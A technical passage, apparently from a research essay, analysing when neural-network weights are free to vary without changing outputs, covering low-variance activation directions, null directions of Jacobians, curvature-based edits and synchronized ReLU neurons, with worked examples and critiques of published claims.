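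*SD-Cache* (2026) measures all 288 groups of keys and values in Qwen3-4B Instruct on 12 documents of 768 tokens each. The vectors have 128 dimensions and are centered within each document, excluding its first token. Capturing 90% of the variance takes 43 directions for keys and 77 for values (medians over the groups), compared with 103 for random vectors with equal variance in all directions. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) similarly finds that most heads in the final layer of its model reach 90% of the variance of the values in under half the dimensions. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) finds low stable rank for queries, keys and values throughout Llama 70B, slightly lower for queries and keys than for values. This last result is weak evidence because a single large direction is enough to bring stable rank close to 1.

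Two things limit how many weights these results can free. *SD-Cache* takes its measurements before the model rotates each key by an angle that depends on the key's position in the text, and a relation among unrotated keys may not hold after the rotation. More importantly, the unused directions can differ between documents. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (2026) finds that a few directions account for nearly all the variation in attention, but that these directions change with every context. If one document leaves direction A unused and another leaves direction B unused, a fixed weight along either direction still affects one of the documents. *KV-CoRE* (2026) also reports that the effective rank of keys and values varies with the subject and language of the text.

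### Where low variance still matters

Deleting a direction sets the weights along it to zero. This raises the loss by about w²s², where w is the size of those weights before deletion and s is the size of the activations along the direction. A small s therefore does not guarantee a small increase if w is large, or if many small directions are deleted together.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that 2 of the 768 directions in GPT-2's residual stream hold 90% of the variance after the fourth of its twelve blocks. Salfati then kept only the highest-variance directions in the middle blocks and measured perplexity, which was 47 for the intact model. Perplexity rose to 524 with 64 directions, which hold about 99% of the variance, and to 145 with 256 directions, which hold about 99.9%. The 512 directions deleted in the second case therefore matter for predicting text, even though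 they hold only about 0.1% of the variance.

Much of the concentration of variance in GPT-2's activations comes from the first token of each text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction holds 96.7% of the variance on texts of up to 128 tokens, and that leaving out the first token reduces that direction's share to 3.9%. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues had found that the first direction of their basis for GPT-2 mainly indicates whether a token comes first in the text, where activations are unusually large. The first token explains much less of the concentration in Pythia 160M, where leaving it out only reduces the leading direction's share from 92.4% to 88.2%.

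In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compared how variance is spread across dimensions with how many dimensions predictions require in six language models. Quemy compressed the final residual stream in several ways and recorded how many dimensions were needed to keep perplexity on held-out text within 5% of its original value.

| Model | Width | Directions holding 90% of variance | Share of width needed |
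| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 2 | 83% |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1 | 75% |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 309 | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 896 | 335 | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 1,024 | 456 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3,584 | 723 | 71% |

The number of directions that hold 90% of the variance ranges from 1 to 723, while the share of the width that the models need stays between 71% and 88%. These shares are upper limits, because a better compression method might lower them. They suggest that about 12% to 29% of the final residual stream is dispensable at a 5% tolerance. It may be dispensable for reasons other than low variance, because some of the compression methods also chose directions by their effect on the output.

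The need for so many dimensions comes mostly from rare words. In GPT-2 small, 34% of tokens keep nearly the same prediction with only 8 dimensions, while 39% need more than 128, and these tend to be rare. This is consistent with low-variance directions carrying features that are seldom present. A tolerance on average loss can therefore count weights as free even though the model depends on them for unusual text. *ReasonCACHE* provides further evidence that low-variance directions can still affect the output. It trains additional key and value vectors to improve a model's reasoning without changing its weights, and the trained value vectors have 80% of their energy outside the directions that the model's own values mostly occupy.

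High variance is an equally poor guide to how much a direction affects the output. Quemy removed the variation along the two highest-variance directions in GPT-2 small, keeping the average, and the model's predictions did not get worse. Quemy also moved the final activations the same distance along different directions and measured the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The divergence averaged 0.56 for random directions and was only 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance. For eight directions chosen for their effect on the output, it was 6.0. A layer's activations can therefore vary most along directions that hardly affect the output. The activation Gram matrix doesn't measure that effect because it is computed from the layer's activations alone.

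## Low-rank Jacobians: signals that later layers ignore

How much a direction in a layer affects the output depends on derivatives. Suppose m activations feed d neurons with preactivations p₁, …, p_d. At one input x, the Jacobian J(x) holds the derivatives ∂fₖ/∂pᵢ, with a row for each of the K outputs and a column for each neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues multiply these columns in pairs and average over the data:

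Bᵢₕ = (1/n) Σₓ Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂pᵢ)(∂fₖ/∂pₕ)

The resulting matrix B is the layer's gradient Gram matrix. For any direction v in the space of preactivations,

vᵀBv = (1/n) Σₓ ‖J(x)v‖²

If this is zero, v is a null direction of B. That requires J(x)v = 0 on every input, so small changes to the preactivations along v leave all the outputs unchanged to first order.

Each null direction v of B gives m Hessian-flat directions among the weights, one for each incoming activation. Adding t·vᵢ to the weight from activation aⱼ into each neuron i, for all the neurons at once, changes the preactivations by t·aⱼ(x)·v. To first order, the outputs then change by t·aⱼ(x)·J(x)v, which is zero. A linear relation among the activations gives d free directions, one for each neuron. With 100 activations feeding 50 neurons, a null direction of B gives 100 flat directions and a linear relation gives 50. These two sets of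 directions can overlap.

For example, suppose later layers depend on p₁ and p₂ only through their sum, so that the null direction is (1, −1). If there are three incoming activations, and neuron 1 has weights (2, 0, 1) and neuron 2 has weights (1, 3, 0), then p₁ + p₂ = 3a₁ + 3a₂ + a₃. Adding (5, −2, 1) to neuron 1's weights and subtracting it from neuron 2's gives (7, −2, 2) and (−4, 5, −1), which leaves the sum unchanged. The same is true for any other vector, so three of the six weight dimensions have no effect.

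Layer normalization also gives GPT-2 an exact null direction. Adding the same number to all 768 coordinates of the residual stream does not change the output, because layer normalization subtracts the mean before every later component. Adding a constant to all the outgoing weights of one hidden neuron in an MLP therefore also leaves the output unchanged, which gives each MLP 3,072 free directions, one per hidden neuron. Like the linear relation that layer normalization creates, these directions do not depend on the data.

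### How far the weights can move

With linearly dependent activations, the preactivations stay the same, so the later layers don't matter. Here the preactivations change, and the outputs stay the same only if the later layers cancel that change. The Jacobian describes those layers only for small changes.

In a ReLU network, a weight change is "small" if no neuron switches on or off at any input in the dataset. Within that range, the outputs at each input x are a linear function of the preactivations plus a constant, so J(x) describes the later layers exactly. If v is a null direction of B, changing the weights Wᵢⱼ by t·vᵢuⱼ for some vector u changes the preactivations by t(u·a(x))·v and the outputs by exactly t(u·a(x))·J(x)v = 0. On a finite dataset where no preactivation is exactly zero, the nearest switch is some positive distance away, and every null direction of B is free up to that distance.

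The sum s = ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂) equals 5 on an input where p₁ = 3 and p₂ = 2. Subtracting t from p₂ and adding it to p₁ leaves s at 5 until t = 2, when neuron 2 turns off. After that, s = 3 + t, which reaches 8 at t = 5. Neurons in later layers can also change state and limit t further.

More data shortens the free distance, because some input will lie closer to a change of state. Suppose p₁ is always large and p₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 inputs, the smallest p₂, and so the exactly free distance, is about 0.001. But going a little further adds little error. Changing the two biases to move an amount t from p₂ to p₁ turns neuron 2 off only on the inputs where p₂ is below t. On those inputs s is too large by t − p₂, so the average squared error is t³/3. A tolerance of ε = 0.0001 allows t to reach 0.067, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary direction with loss t². In practice,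 the tolerance matters more than the exact distance to the nearest change of state.

Smooth activation functions offer no such exactly free distance in general. Suppose two neurons have the same preactivation p on every input, and later layers use g(p₁) + g(p₂), where g is smooth. The derivatives with respect to p₁ and p₂ are equal, so (1, −1) is again a null direction. Moving t from one preactivation to the other gives

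g(p + t) + g(p − t) ≈ 2g(p) + g″(p)·t²

The first-order terms cancel, but the second-order term remains. For GELU, the smooth function that GPT-2 uses in place of ReLU, g″(0) is about 0.80, so near p = 0 the sum changes by about 0.80t² and the loss is about 0.64t⁴. The Hessian is zero along this direction, but the direction is not free. On its own, it would count as half a parameter. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn about higher-order terms and do not claim that a null direction of the Jacobians always frees m parameters.

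### When a rank drop carries back to earlier layers

By the chain rule, the Jacobian from an early layer to the output is the product of the Jacobians between adjacent layers. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a rank drop in the Gram matrix of any one of these factors necessarily causes a rank drop in the gradient Gram matrix of every earlier layer. If this were true, one such drop would create flat directions in every layer before it.

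The two-neuron sum is a counterexample. Let the dataset have two inputs, with only neuron 1 on for one of them and only neuron 2 on for the other:

| Input | p₁ | p₂ | s | Derivatives of s by activations | Derivatives of s by preactivations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 1 | −1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| x₂ | −1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The derivatives with respect to the activations are (1, 1) on both inputs, so their Gram matrix has rank 1 and (1, −1) is a null direction. The derivatives with respect to the preactivations are (1, 0) on x₁ and (0, 1) on x₂. Their Gram matrix B has ½ in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so it has full rank. Adding t to p₁ and subtracting it from p₂ makes s equal to 1 + t on x₁ and 1 − t on x₂ for small t. The loss is then t², so the direction isn't even Hessian-flat.

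The claim is true for each input separately, since a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. At x₁ the product has the null direction (0, 1), and at x₂ it has (1, 0). But B has a null direction only if the same direction is null for every input, and here none is.

The failure can be much larger. Suppose 512 ReLU neurons feed a single output through nonzero weights. The map from activations to output has rank 1 and 511 null directions. Before the ReLU, the rank of B equals the number of linearly independent firing patterns among the 512 neurons. This rank is 1 if every neuron is always on, and can reach 512 if the patterns vary enough.

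A rank drop carries back through an invertible linear map that is the same for every input. If M is this map and v is a null direction after it, M⁻¹v is a null direction before it. When M connects layers of equal width but is not invertible, the earlier layer has at least as many null directions as the later one. A narrower earlier layer can have fewer. For example, if one number p feeds two neurons and later layers use only the sum of their preactivations, the two-neuron layer has a null direction, but changing p still changes the sum.

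For a null direction v to carry back through a ReLU, all the neurons with nonzero entries in v must be on for the same inputs. The ReLU then multiplies v by 1 on those inputs and by 0 on the others, so v stays a null direction. The remaining neurons can have any firing patterns. If later layers completely ignore a single neuron, the corresponding null direction always carries back, because it has only one nonzero entry.

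Transformers rarely meet the claim's premise. Each block adds its result to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a matrix R. The Jacobian loses rank only if R exactly cancels the identity in some direction. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed these Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. The typical ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value in a layer was between about 100 and 1,000,000. These ratios are often large but finite, so a typical block shrinks some directions greatly relative to others without removing any.

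### Low rank at one input and over the whole dataset

A weight has the same value on every input, so a direction leaves it free to vary only if the later layers ignore that direction on every input. A low-rank Jacobian at a single input is much easier to find. ReLU networks have one whenever neurons are off, because each of these neurons contributes a column of zeros to J(x). Hebbar noted in 2022 that where a ReLU destroys information, it often also sets the gradients of earlier weights to zero. But a different set of neurons is off on each input, so the zeros don't produce a null direction common to all inputs.

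In Llama models, the residual stream vector h(x) that enters the last normalization is itself another null direction at every input. The normalization divides h(x) by its root-mean-square size, so making h(x) slightly longer has no effect on the output, apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator. Because h(x) points in a different direction for each text, no fixed change to the weights can exploit this invariance on all texts.

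A small number of outputs also limits the rank at one input. J(x) has K rows, so in a layer of 512 neurons, a classifier with ten outputs has at least 502 null directions at each input. Over n inputs, the rank of B is at most nK, and for this classifier that limit exceeds 512 once there are 52 inputs. The limit of K applies to a whole dataset only if the later layers are the same linear map on every input, as they are just before a linear output layer. Language models have more outputs than coordinates in the residual stream, so this limit doesn't guarantee them any null directions.

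Averaging the Jacobians over the data does not solve the problem, because derivatives of opposite sign can cancel. In the counterexample, (1, 0) and (0, 1) average to (½, ½), which has (1, −1) as a null direction even though B has none. The derivatives must be squared before averaging or, equivalently, stacked into one tall matrix with nK rows.

### Unused directions in modular-addition transformers

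Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues looked for ignored directions in small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained five networks from different random starts on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and all five reached 100% accuracy on the rest. Each network has one attention layer, one MLP with 512 ReLU neurons, and a residual stream with 128 coordinates.

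They compared two ways of choosing directions in the residual stream. PCA uses only the activations. The local interaction basis starts with PCA, then stacks the Jacobians to the next layer over all the data and rotates to the singular vectors of this stack. It drops directions with near-zero singular values because they have almost no effect on the next layer.

For the point between the attention layer and the MLP, the researchers graphed how strongly each direction affects directions in the next layer. Among the first 25 directions in each network, they counted those with visible incoming connections but no outgoing ones. Across all five networks, they found about 14 such directions with PCA (the ones they list individually add up to 15) and 3 with the local interaction basis. These are about 11% and 2% of the 125 directions inspected in each basis.

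The researchers explain this as leftover information in the residual stream that later layers don't use. The finding is the most direct evidence that data can leave a network with signals that vary but have no effect. The evidence is rough, because the researchers judged connections by eye and expected some false positives, and a connection too weak to see in a graph may not be zero. If three directions per network were exactly null, they would give 3 × 128 = 384 flat directions in the attention layer's output matrix, or 2.3% of its weights. The count covers only the 25 leading directions out of 128, so the number of unused directions could be higher.

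At the last point before the output layer, PCA found unused directions in all five networks. The researchers call this result in some sense trivial, because PCA takes no account of the matrix that follows. Part of the explanation is that the networks have only 113 outputs for 128 coordinates, so at least 15 directions cannot affect any output. Because the output layer is linear, moving any distance along these null directions leaves the outputs unchanged. They free at least 15 × 512 = 7,680 of the 65,536 weights in the MLP's output matrix. This freedom comes from the architecture, although which directions are null depends on the trained weights.

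Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues also tried a version of their method that uses Jacobians to the output instead of to the next layer. The counterexample shows that the two versions can differ sharply in principle, but they gave nearly the same result in one small modular-addition network. To keep 99.9% accuracy, the next-layer version needed 133 connections through the attention layer and 82 through the MLP, while the output version needed 131 and 82.

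An image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons stayed within 0.1 percentage points of its original accuracy when all but 25 connections between each pair of adjacent layers were removed. Since 25 connections can start from at most 25 directions, at least 35 of the 60 directions in each hidden layer are unnecessary at this tolerance. However, accuracy is a coarse test, and the classifier was right less than half the time even before the removal.

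The results for GPT-2 small were less encouraging, because using the Jacobians made little difference. Removing 80% to 95% of the connections raised the loss by less than 0.1 in both the local interaction basis and the PCA basis. A direction can lose most of its connections and still affect the next layer through the few that remain, so these percentages don't measure how many directions have no effect on later layers.

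### Measured Jacobians of language models

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrote the computation of several language models on a single prompt as one matrix for each input token. Most nonlinear steps in these models multiply a linear signal by a factor that also depends on the input, such as an attention weight. Golden froze these factors at their values for the prompt and differentiated what remained. The resulting matrices reproduce the model's final vector for that prompt with a relative error of about one in a million. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices had extremely low rank in models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, meaning that a few singular values were much larger than the rest.

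These matrices differ from the Jacobians that determine Hessian flatness because they leave out how the frozen factors change with the input. For example, the Swish function is g(x) = x·σ(x), where σ is the logistic function. At x = 2, the frozen factor σ(2) is 0.88, which gives the correct output, 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. But the true derivative is 1.09, because σ(x) also rises with x. A direction that the frozen matrix ignores can therefore still affect the output.

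In a later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden reduced the relative error to below 10⁻¹³ but stressed that the matrices differ for every input sequence and do not describe even nearby inputs. The Gram matrix over many prompts can therefore have full rank even if the matrix for each prompt has low rank.

Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the true Jacobians of successive layers to see how a small change spreads through the model. They calculated effective rank from the squared singular values, using the same formula as for variances. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effective rank was about 436 out of 4,096 for the last layer and 6.7 for all the layers together. For all the layers of Gemma 4 E4B, it was 5.9. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank over all the layers fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it. The paper describes this fall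 as two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about eight.

Fernando and Guitchounts interpret the Llama result to mean that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive to the end. Effective rank does not support so strong a conclusion, for the same reason as with activations. If one singular value were 140 and the other 4,095 were all 1, the effective rank would be about 6.7, the same as in Llama, yet the network would not shrink any direction.

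One of their experiments suggests that amplification is an important cause of the low effective rank. They split each Jacobian into a part that fixes its eigenvalues and a part that feeds one direction into another. Removing the second part raised the effective rank in Llama from 7.1 to 45.4. As they put it back, the overall size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude. When a few directions grow very large, the effective rank falls, but this would not free any weights along the other directions. The measurements do establish that training makes the output much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

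### Combining gradients with activations

A weight's effect on the loss depends on both Gram matrices. For two weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₕₗ in the same layer, the second derivative of the behavioral loss is

(2/n) Σₓ aⱼ(x)·aₗ(x) · Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂pᵢ)(∂fₖ/∂pₕ)

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse introduced in 2015, replaces this average of products with a product of averages, 2·Gⱼₗ·Bᵢₕ, where G is the activation Gram matrix. This makes the second derivatives of a large layer practical to compute. Each pairing of an eigenvector of G with an eigenvector of B gives a direction in weight space, and moving a distance t along it gives a loss of t² times the product of the two eigenvalues.

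Under this approximation, a weight direction can be nearly free even when neither matrix has a negligible eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue of G and an eigenvalue of B are both 0.01, their product is 0.0001, so the weights can move by 1 in the corresponding direction within a tolerance of ε = 0.0001. Counting only the eigenvalues below ε in each matrix would miss this direction. However, the approximation treats activations and derivatives as independent, which we have no reason to expect in ReLU networks.

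*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) applies K-FAC to the language model OLMo-2 7B, using about 20 million tokens of text. It computes gradients for tokens sampled from the model's own predictions instead of the correct next tokens, so the resulting curvature is that of the behavioral loss in its KL form.

They then tested what the flatter directions do. In three MLPs late in the network, they kept the directions with the most curvature until these held 60% of the total, and set the weights along all the others to zero. Perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, but the effects on particular abilities differed widely:

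| Task | Performance after the edit, relative to the original |
| --- | --- |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues explain this by the fact that curvature is averaged over the data. A memorized passage depends strongly on a few weight directions, but different passages depend on different ones. Each of these directions therefore matters on so few inputs that its average curvature is low, while directions that many inputs depend on have high average curvature.

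The edit shows that directions which look comparatively flat on average can contain specific knowledge. Accuracy changed by only a few points on factual questions about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on questions about the rarest relations, such as a company's chief executive. The edit does not test null directions, however, because the directions it removed held 40% of the curvature and it set the weights along them to zero.

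## Neurons that switch on and off together

When several ReLU neurons always switch on and off together, a layer can have free weights even if its activations are linearly independent and later layers respond to every direction. Bushnaq and colleagues describe such a network as performing "fewer operations", because the neurons that switch together apply only one nonlinear step between them.

The firing pattern of neuron i is a list with one number rᵢ(x) for each input x, which is 1 if the preactivation pᵢ(x) is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron's activation is therefore rᵢ(x)·pᵢ(x). Two neurons in the same layer are synchronized if their firing patterns are equal on every input in the dataset. Neurons synchronized with the same neuron are also synchronized with each other, so each layer divides into separate groups called synchronized blocks. A neuron that isn't synchronized with any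 other is a block of one.

Only the on-off pattern has to match. On three inputs, one neuron could have activations 5, 0.1 and 0 while the other has 0.2, 8 and 0.

### A block is a linear map with one switch

Take a synchronized block S. Let W_S be the matrix of its incoming weights, with one row per neuron, and U_S the matrix of its outgoing weights, with one column per neuron. The block's preactivations are W_S a(x). All its neurons share the switch r_S(x), so the block adds

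U_S · r_S(x) · W_S a(x) = r_S(x) · (U_S W_S) a(x)

to the preactivations of the next layer. The switch is a single number, so it can move to the front, and only the product U_S W_S matters. As with the value and output matrices of an attention head, any invertible matrix C can then go between the two factors:

W_S → C W_S and U_S → U_S C⁻¹

*From Global to Local* (2025) lists the same move among the global symmetries of deep linear networks, where it works for all inputs and all weights. In a ReLU network, it works only for neurons that switch on and off together, and only on the data where they do. The argument also applies to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative preactivations by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

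### The condition on C

The new preactivations are C times the old ones, and the derivation assumes that the switches have not changed. The assumption holds if every entry of C is zero or positive. When the block is on, all its old preactivations are positive. An invertible matrix can't have a row of zeros, so each new preactivation is a sum of one or more positive multiples of the old ones and is positive too. When the block is off, the old preactivations are zero or negative, and so are the new ones. The inverse C⁻¹ usually has negative entries, but they don't affect the block's switches because C⁻¹ only multiplies outgoing weights.

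Bushnaq and colleagues require the entries of C to be nonnegative when a whole layer is synchronized, and strictly positive within smaller blocks. Nonnegative entries are enough in both cases. Requiring strictly positive entries would exclude the trained network itself, for which C is the identity matrix.

Small negative entries also work on a finite dataset. Suppose C adds t times neuron k's preactivation to neuron i's. Any positive t works, and a negative t works as long as neuron i's preactivation keeps its sign on every input. If no preactivation is exactly zero, t must therefore be greater than minus the smallest ratio pᵢ(x)/pₖ(x) in the dataset. Adding data can lower this ratio but not raise it, so the range of allowed negative t may shrink. Any positive t still works as long as the neurons stay synchronized.

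### Three neurons worked through

Suppose a block of three neurons has these preactivations on four inputs, and one neuron of the next layer reads the block with weights 1, −1 and 2:

| Input | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | Block's contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 − 1 + 8 = 9 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 − 3 + 2 = 0 |
| x₃ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 |
| x₄ | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 (all off) |

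Let C add neuron 2's preactivation to neuron 1's, which means adding neuron 2's incoming weights to neuron 1's. The new values of p₁ are 3, 4, 5 and −3, which have the same signs as before. Multiplying the outgoing weights by C⁻¹ changes them from (1, −1, 2) to (1, −2, 2). The contributions are now 3 − 2 + 8 = 9, 4 − 6 + 2 = 0, 5 − 4 + 4 = 5 and 0, the same as before.

C can instead subtract a multiple of neuron 2's preactivation. The ratios p₁/p₂ on the four inputs are 2, 1/3, 3/2 and 1/2, so t must stay above −1/3. At t = −0.4, p₁ on x₂ becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and neuron 1 switches off. The outgoing weights are (1, −0.6, 2), so the contribution on x₂ is −1.8 + 2 = 0.2 instead of 0. The other three inputs still give the right result.

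Several entries of C can change at once as long as C stays invertible. In a block of two neurons, setting all four entries to 1 would give both neurons the same preactivation, and no choice of outgoing weights could recover the difference between the original two preactivations. As C approaches this matrix, the neurons' incoming weights approach each other, and their outgoing weights generally grow without limit, with opposite signs.

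*Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes paths of this shape that training can follow, along which the loss falls extremely slowly. At the far end of a path, the two neurons together compute an ordinary neuron plus a linear function of the input multiplied by the derivative of the activation function. For ReLU, that derivative is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so a synchronized pair can compute the extra term. Once two ReLU neurons are synchronized on a finite dataset, they reach this limit exactly, and moving further along the path, with the right correction to the outgoing weights, leaves the outputs unchanged.

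### Counting the free directions

A block of |S| neurons has |S|² independent entries in C. The |S| diagonal entries only rescale individual neurons, which every ReLU network permits on all inputs. Synchronization therefore adds |S|(|S| − 1) new directions, or two for each pair of neurons in the block. The block of three neurons has nine free directions, of which three are rescalings and six are new. Since C never mixes neurons from different blocks, the total count is the sum of the counts for each block.

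Larger blocks matter much more than small ones. The table shows four ways to divide a layer of 12 neurons:

| Blocks | Sum of squared sizes | Ordinary rescalings | New directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 single neurons | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 6 pairs | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 blocks of four | 48 | 12 | 36 |
| 1 block of twelve | 144 | 12 | 132 |

Bushnaq and colleagues also write that there are as many free directions as synchronized neurons. This is true of the new directions when every block is a pair, but a block of three neurons has six new directions.

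Even so, synchronization adds few new directions compared with the number of weights. If every neuron in a layer belongs to a block of size |S| and has m incoming and K outgoing weights, the new directions amount to a fraction (|S| − 1)/(m + K) of the layer's weights. In OPT 6.7B, a language model that uses ReLU, each hidden neuron of an MLP has 4,096 incoming and 4,096 outgoing weights. If every hidden neuron had one synchronized partner, the new directions would amount to 0.012% of the MLP weights. Reaching 1% would take blocks of about 83 neurons. A single linear relation among the hidden activations of one MLP adds 4,096 directions, while a synchronized pair adds two.

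#### When the preactivations are linearly dependent

Suppose that p₃ = p₁ + p₂ on every input. The three neurons switch on and off together, so their activations satisfy the same relation. For each neuron in the next layer, the weights from these three neurons can therefore already change in one direction without affecting that neuron's input. Some choices of C add no new freedom, because they leave all three preactivations unchanged and only change the outgoing weights in this way.

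To avoid counting these twice, let q be the number of linearly independent preactivations in the block. Each neuron's preactivation can then change in only q independent ways, which gives |S|·q directions for the block, or |S|(q − 1) after subtracting the rescalings. In the example, q is 2, and three new directions remain out of six.

Bushnaq and colleagues count q² directions instead of |S|·q. Their count can be too low. For example, two neurons with identical incoming weights have q = 1, so the q² formula gives one direction, but each neuron can be rescaled separately, which gives two. The formula is right if the outgoing weights also have rank q and we remove the overlap with directions that have no effect on later layers. That correction is part of the exact count in a later section.

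The corrected formula also implies that synchronization adds no freedom for exact duplicates, because q = 1 makes |S|(q − 1) zero. All their extra freedom comes from the linear relations between their activations and, if their outgoing weights are also proportional, from an ignored direction.

#### Using the freedom to remove connections

Bushnaq and colleagues propose using C to simplify a network. They set C to the inverse of a square part of the block's incoming weight matrix, with one column per neuron in the block. Multiplying by C turns that part into the identity matrix, so |S|(|S| − 1) of its weights become zero, one for each new free direction.

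The sign condition can fail because the inverse usually has negative entries, often large ones. In the three-neuron example, the combination p₁ − p₂ is 1 on x₁ and −2 on x₂, although the block is on for both. A ReLU applied to this combination would wrongly set it to zero on x₂. Applying the block's original switch to the new coordinates keeps the simplified description correct, but the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU layer. The equation in the paper that moves C inside the ReLU holds only when the sign condition does.

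### Neurons that are almost synchronized

Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exact synchronization to be common in real models. They call neurons approximately synchronized if their activations differ meaningfully on only a few inputs. How much a disagreement costs follows from the same change as before, which adds t times neuron k's preactivation to neuron i's, with t positive, and corrects k's outgoing weight to compensate. Let uᵢ be the weight from neuron i to some neuron of the next layer. On inputs where i and k agree, that neuron's preactivation stays the same. On inputs where they disagree, it changes by

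|uᵢ| · min(|pᵢ|, t|pₖ|)

For example, let pᵢ = −1, pₖ = 4, t = 1 and uᵢ = 1. Neuron i was off, but its new preactivation is 3, so it now adds 3. The correction to k's outgoing weight subtracts 4, so the net change is −1. Its size equals the smaller number, |pᵢ|.

The change never exceeds |uᵢ||pᵢ|, however large t becomes. Suppose uᵢ = 1, the next layer is the output, and the neurons disagree on 1% of inputs, where |pᵢ| is 0.1. The behavioral loss is then at most 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 for any t, so the direction counts as free at a tolerance of ε = 0.0001. Neurons with similar incoming weights often disagree in this harmless way, because their preactivations are nearly the same and can differ in sign only where both are close to zero.

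Now suppose the neurons still agree on 99% of inputs, but both preactivations have size 10 on the remaining 1%. At t = 1 the loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1. To stay within the tolerance, t can be no larger than 0.01. An ordinary direction with loss t² has the same limit, so agreement on 99% of inputs does not allow a larger t here.

The paper's measure of mismatch is meant to account for this, but its formula contains an error. It averages (rᵢpᵢ − rᵢpᵢ′)² over the data and sums over pairs of neurons i and i′ in the block. This compares two different preactivations, so it is generally nonzero even for perfectly synchronized neurons. In the three-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 contribute (2 − 1)² = 1 on input x₁. Changing the second term to rᵢ′pᵢ corrects the error. The measure is then the average of pᵢ² over the data, counting only inputs where the two neurons disagree, and it matches the limit on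 the loss derived above.

Percentages of agreement are also misleading because many neurons are rarely on. Two neurons that are each on for 0.5% of inputs, and never together, agree on 99% of inputs. *LLM in a flash* (2023) found that an average of 3.3% of the MLP neurons in OPT 6.7B are on for a given token. Two unrelated neurons that are each on 3.3% of the time agree on about 94% of tokens by chance.

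A better simple measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of inputs on which both neurons are on divided by the number on which at least one is on. It is 1 for synchronized neurons that are on for at least one input and 0 for neurons that are never on together. It still ignores the size of the preactivations, so it can't replace the mismatch measure.

### Which neurons fire together in real networks

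There is very little direct evidence of how common synchronization is in trained networks. In the contribution statement of their 2024 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues credit one researcher with experiments on neuron synchronization, but they report no results from those experiments. In their forum post announcing the work, they list the mechanism but give no frequencies, and the comments are about other parts of the work.

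The closest measurements come from engineers who want to run language models on devices with little memory. A ReLU neuron that is off outputs zero, so the device can leave its weights in slower flash storage. If certain neurons are usually on together, storing their weights side by side lets the device load them in one read.

*LLM in a flash* tested this idea on OPT 6.7B, using text from the C4 dataset of web pages. For each neuron, the researchers found its "closest friend", the neuron in the same layer that is most often on at the same time. Each neuron and its closest friend were on together at least 95% of the time. For neurons that ranked lower by this measure, the average was about 86%.

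This pattern comes from a few very active neurons rather than from widespread near-synchronization. When each neuron was stored next to its closest friend, the device repeatedly loaded the same few neurons, because very active neurons were the closest friends of almost all the others. Suppose neuron A is on for 3% of tokens and neuron B for 60%, and B is on for 95% of the tokens that turn A on. Their Jaccard similarity is still under 5%, because B is usually on without A. An exactly synchronized partner would be on every time the neuron was, so it would rank at least level with the very active neurons. The failure of the storage scheme is therefore mild evidence against exact synchronization being common in this model.

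*ReLU² Wins* (2024) also found very active neurons in models of about 7 billion parameters. In the lower layers of an OPT model of this size, the top 20% of neurons account for more than 80% of all activations. Models with 1 billion parameters showed no such clear group. When a model has very active neurons, counts of how often two neurons are on together reflect how active each neuron is more than whether the two switch together.

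*RIPPLE* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which reports strongly correlated firing in several language models and datasets, has the same problem. It counts how often each pair of neurons is on together and divides by the total for all pairs. This measure gives a high score to a pair that is nearly always on, even if its few disagreements are important, and a low score to a perfectly synchronized pair that is rarely on. Placing frequently co-active neurons side by side in storage, along with better caching and merged reads, cut data transfer time by a factor of up to 5.93. That is good evidence that firing is far from random, but a storage scheme needs only frequent overlap, while the weights are free only if the neurons also switch off together.

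*Emergent Specialization* (2025) studies a narrower group, neurons that affect how language models predict rare tokens. It correlates their activations over selected tokens from C4 and sorts the neurons into clusters. Correlation is a different measure from synchronization. Two synchronized neurons can have weakly correlated activations if their activation strengths vary independently while they are on. Even when the correlation is high, there can be many inputs where one neuron is slightly active and the other is off.

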